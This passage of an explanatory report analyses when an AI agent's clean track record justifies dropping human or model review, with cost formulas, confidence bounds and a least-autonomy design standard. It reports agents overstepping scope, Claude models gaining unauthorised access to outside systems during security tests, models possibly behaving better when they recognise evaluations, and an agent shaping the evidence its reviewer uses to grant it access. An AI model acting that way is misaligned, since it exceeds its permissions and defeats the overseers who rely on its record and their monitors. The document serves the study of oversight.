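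People are therefore most useful for answering questions about what they want, which no reviewer can look up, and less useful for spotting a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its study suggests that this will work only if they get fewer requests than the testers did, each with a clear explanation of what it would do.

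Suppose an agent asks to delete 14 old branches from a shared server. A prompt that shows only the delete command makes it easy to click "approve" without checking. A better prompt would quote the user's original request, list the branches, and mark any that contain unmerged work or belong to a colleague. The system should get those details from the server's records and show them to the user before any explanation from the agent.

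## What track record would justify a wider boundary?

Reviewing an agent's actions takes time and money even when every action is harmless. After months of good behavior, an agent's owner may therefore want to widen its permission boundary by letting it take some kinds of action without review. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm the review was preventing, and a clean record is weaker evidence about that than it seems.

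### When review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action of a given kind is out of scope, and L the loss if it goes ahead. Let r be the share of such actions the reviewer stops, and c the cost of reviewing one action, including the legitimate work that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Review pays when:

p × r × L > c

Suppose one action in 1,000 is out of scope and each of those causes a $5,000 loss. Without review, the owner loses an average of $5 per action. Anthropic measured catch rates of r = 0.89 for auto mode and r = 0.136 for people, so review is worth up to $4.45 per action if auto mode does it and up to $0.68 if a person does. At $60 an hour, $0.68 pays for about 41 seconds of that person's time.

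A reviewing model is cheaper, but its mistakes also cost money. Suppose it costs $0.02 per action to run and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's first version did. If each wrong block wastes $20 of someone's time, that adds $0.08 per action, so c is $0.10. Manual approval can also slow down other work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, although more productive developers may have been quicker to switch.

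The right value of r depends on the kind of failure. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review stopped 99.3% of planted instructions that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they thought most of the missed cases weren't serious. An owner who mainly fears deletions should use a figure for deletions.

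### How much a clean record proves

With c at $0.10, r at 0.89 and L at $5,000, review costs more than it saves once p falls below c/(rL), or about 1 in 44,500. The owner can't observe p directly, so they have to estimate it from the agent's record.

Suppose an agent takes n independent actions and never oversteps. If its real failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate the owner can't yet rule out with 95% confidence:

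(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the owner needs 30,000 runs without a failure. If the agent fails once, the owner needs about 47,000 runs in total.

Combining the two formulas shows that the owner needs about 3rL/c clean actions before dropping review. The number grows in proportion to the possible loss:

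| Loss from one out-of-scope action | Review stops paying below | Clean actions needed | Time at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 445 | 1,335 | 2 weeks |
| $5,000 | 1 in 44,500 | 133,500 | 3.7 years |
| $500,000 | 1 in 4.45 million | 13.35 million | 366 years |

An owner who will accept a best guess of the failure rate needs a shorter track record. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the expected rate after n clean actions is 1/(n + 2), which cuts the numbers in the table by about two-thirds. The middle row would still take more than a year.

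Often the easiest way to shorten the wait is to reduce L. If the owner keeps good backups, so that a wrong deletion costs $50 to repair instead of $5,000, two weeks of clean work may be enough.

### Why real records prove less

The 3/n formula assumes that each run independently tests the same agent on the same kind of work. In AuthorizationBench, an agent that overstepped on a task was likely to do so again when it repeated the task, and presumably one that stays in scope will usually keep doing so. Thirty thousand summaries of open issues are therefore good evidence of how the agent will behave on the next summary, but little evidence of how it will behave when fixing a build.

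Widening the boundary also changes the work the agent does. An agent with read-only access has had no chance to misuse write access, so its record doesn't cover that permission. The owner can add write access alone, keep reviewing how the agent uses it, and start a new count.

The agent may not stay the same for long enough either, since a developer will probably replace the model several times in 3.7 years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the company's newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with the developer's. But it lists as one limitation of this argument that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

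A record also contains only the failures that somebody found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth turned up in August, seven months after it happened, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. If checks detect only three-quarters of failures, n runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 4/n on the failure rate, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 40,000 runs.

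Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Three incidents in the original 141,000 runs, in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, is a rate of one in 47,000. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the larger search deliberately included many runs in which the model probably had no route to an outside system. An owner should likewise count only the occasions on which the agent could have overstepped.

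Agents may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If an agent thought only a tenth of 30,000 test runs were real, and behaved carefully in the rest because it recognised them as tests, the record would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000.

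Staged tests can also make an agent look less trustworthy than it is. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. An agent that believes nothing is real may take risks it would avoid in ordinary work. Random checks on real work avoid errors in both directions better than staged tests do, but they build up evidence slowly. Checking 1% of 133,500 actions gives a sample of 1,335, which can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 445.

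### Losses that no record can cover

The review rule compares reviewing an action with letting it through, and leaves out the option of forbidding it. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the reviewer stops 89% of out-of-scope actions, about one action in 9,100 is out of scope and still goes ahead. Over 10,000 actions, there is a 67% chance of at least one such miss. If each miss costs $5,000, the owner can expect to lose about $5,500 over those actions and treat it as a running cost. But if a miss could destroy the only copy of the company's data, the owner can't average that loss over the actions that went well.

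If an action is worth v to the owner, forbidding it is better than reviewing it when:

v < p(1 − r)L + c

For a loss L of $50 million, the right-hand side is about $5,500 per action, and few routine actions are worth that much. If nobody can put an upper limit on L, no number of clean actions can be shown to be enough.

Actions like these may be rare enough to handle separately. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an owner who required human approval for every irreversible action would get about 80 requests per 10,000 actions. But Claude classified each action in isolation, so it could miss a series of reversible steps that together do permanent damage.

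The rule also overstates the value of review when the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose half of an agent's out-of-scope actions come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer stops 10% of those and 95% of the rest. Then r is 52.5%, and review in the $5,000 example is worth $2.63 per action, down from $4.45. The owner may not notice if the reviewer also compiles the agent's record, because the actions that both models misread will be recorded as clean. The owner would get a better estimate of both p and r by having people or an unrelated model check a random sample of approved actions.

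### Agents that are safe only separately

A track record usually describes one agent, but several agents together can do what none could do alone. To address this problem, Parisel proposes a design standard called least autonomy, which limits agents' reach regardless of how well they have behaved.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with departments as branches and individual files, queues and keys as leaves. The distance between actions on two different resources is:

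d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the top of the tree as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and reflects how sensitive the resources are. With F at 1.75, two resources within one finance team are about 0.014 apart, while one in finance and one in engineering are about 0.22 apart. A resource in operations and one in the legal department, which belong to different main branches, are 0.875 apart.

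Parisel's term for an agent's reach, counting the agents it can influence, is "effective autonomy". A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets these conditions:

- No two actions within any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a budget the owner sets.
- The owner has explicitly allowed every significant link through which one agent can influence another.
- No two agents can combine their powers in a way the policy forbids, for example because one can influence the agent that approves its access.

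The main result is that the conditions control different risks, so meeting one doesn't guarantee the others. In Parisel's example, one agent requests access to a release and another decides whether to grant it. Each agent's effective autonomy spans at most 0.22, well within its budget of 0.5. But the pair fails because the first agent writes the evidence that the second reads before deciding, so it can influence the decision about its own access.

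If an agent supplies the evidence for its own request for wider permissions, its reviewer may approve the request based on bad information. Separate clean records for the agent and the reviewer wouldn't reveal this risk, because each may have behaved well only when the other gave it sound information.

The theory checks a design on paper, and Parisel hasn't tested it on working systems. It also measures how far apart resources are, not what an agent does to them. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, so an owner who widened an agent's access from reading to deleting would see no change in its measured reach. Parisel leaves the severity of different operations to future work.

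### How users extend autonomy

Users widen boundaries on much less evidence than the table suggests they need. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The data came from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic introduced auto mode.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That can work well when a mistake develops slowly, but it doesn't help if the agent deletes something before the user can step in.

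Even 750 sessions without a serious failure would rule out only serious failure rates above about 1 in 250. People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the product or gone back to manual approval, so the rise may partly reflect which users stayed.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the agent needed less help, but weaker evidence that it stayed in scope, since completing tasks and overstepping were uncorrelated in AuthorizationBench. People also supervised harder work less, with some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

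### What developers say they are waiting for

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. It treats giving them irrevocable power over important matters as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. For now, it asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing.

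In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues described OpenAI's more specific goal of agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. They wrote, "We do not live in that future today", but suggested that the "far future" they had in mind might arrive as soon as late 2026. They said that agents and the models that monitor them should be able to withstand both outside attacks and failures of judgement.

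Neither company says what failure rate or length of record would justify a wider boundary. The comparison with employees also leaves out how failures spread. An employee who misunderstands a policy is one person making a mistake, but a model may repeat the mistake in thousands of sessions on the same day. A developer can also gather evidence from all those sessions much faster than any single owner could, which helps if the owner's tasks resemble everyone else's.

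An agent may also have a good record partly because it was unable to do harm. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of Anthropic's report.

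METR had used part of the same reasoning in October 2025, when it cited Claude Opus 4's limited abilities in judging the risk of sabotage to be low. That reason weakens as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

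An owner deciding whether to widen an agent's permissions should count only the occasions when the agent had both the access and the ability to do the harm in question. A coding assistant may have a clean record because it never had access to private code and a public channel at the same time, or because it lacked the skill to get around a file protection. Wider permissions would give it that access, and a better model may have that skill.
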